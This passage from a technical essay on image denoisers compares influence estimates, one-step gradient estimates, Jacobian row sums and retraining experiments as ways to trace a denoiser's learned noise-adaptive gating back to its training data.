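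In a large network, H becomes an enormous matrix that researchers have to approximate, and training rarely ends exactly at a minimum. Even when the formula is accurate, the estimates don't show how much of the gate's value is due to each example. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, and so do their estimated influences, so the estimates show only which examples pull the gate up or down from its final value. In the toy denoiser, either noise level alone would lead to c = 0.25, so removing every example with strong noise would leave the final gate unchanged, even though those examples drove almost all of the early learning.

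A simpler estimate covers one training step at a time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues made one by multiplying the gradient of a definition by that of a related question. This is the closest result to an influence estimate for reliability weighting, though it predicts the effect of new examples and does not trace learned behaviour back to old ones. For images, *JaRS* (2026) uses the sums of the Jacobian's rows to find regions that a generator has memorised. Outside those regions, the filters preserve average brightness at intermediate noise levels, so the rows there sum to about one. The method can show which parts of an image are memorised, but not which training image they came from.

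Retraining on changed data takes more compute than estimating influence, but it measures the effect directly, as Lukoianov and colleagues did when they edited the correlations between pixels. The same approach could test what a denoiser needs to develop a gate. Researchers could train one blind denoiser on images that each have uniform noise and another on images whose noise varies from area to area, then give both an image with uneven noise. If only the second widened its filters in the noisier areas, local differences in reliability during training would be necessary for local adaptation. If both did, a denoiser could learn to adapt to noise locally even when the noise was uniform within every training image.
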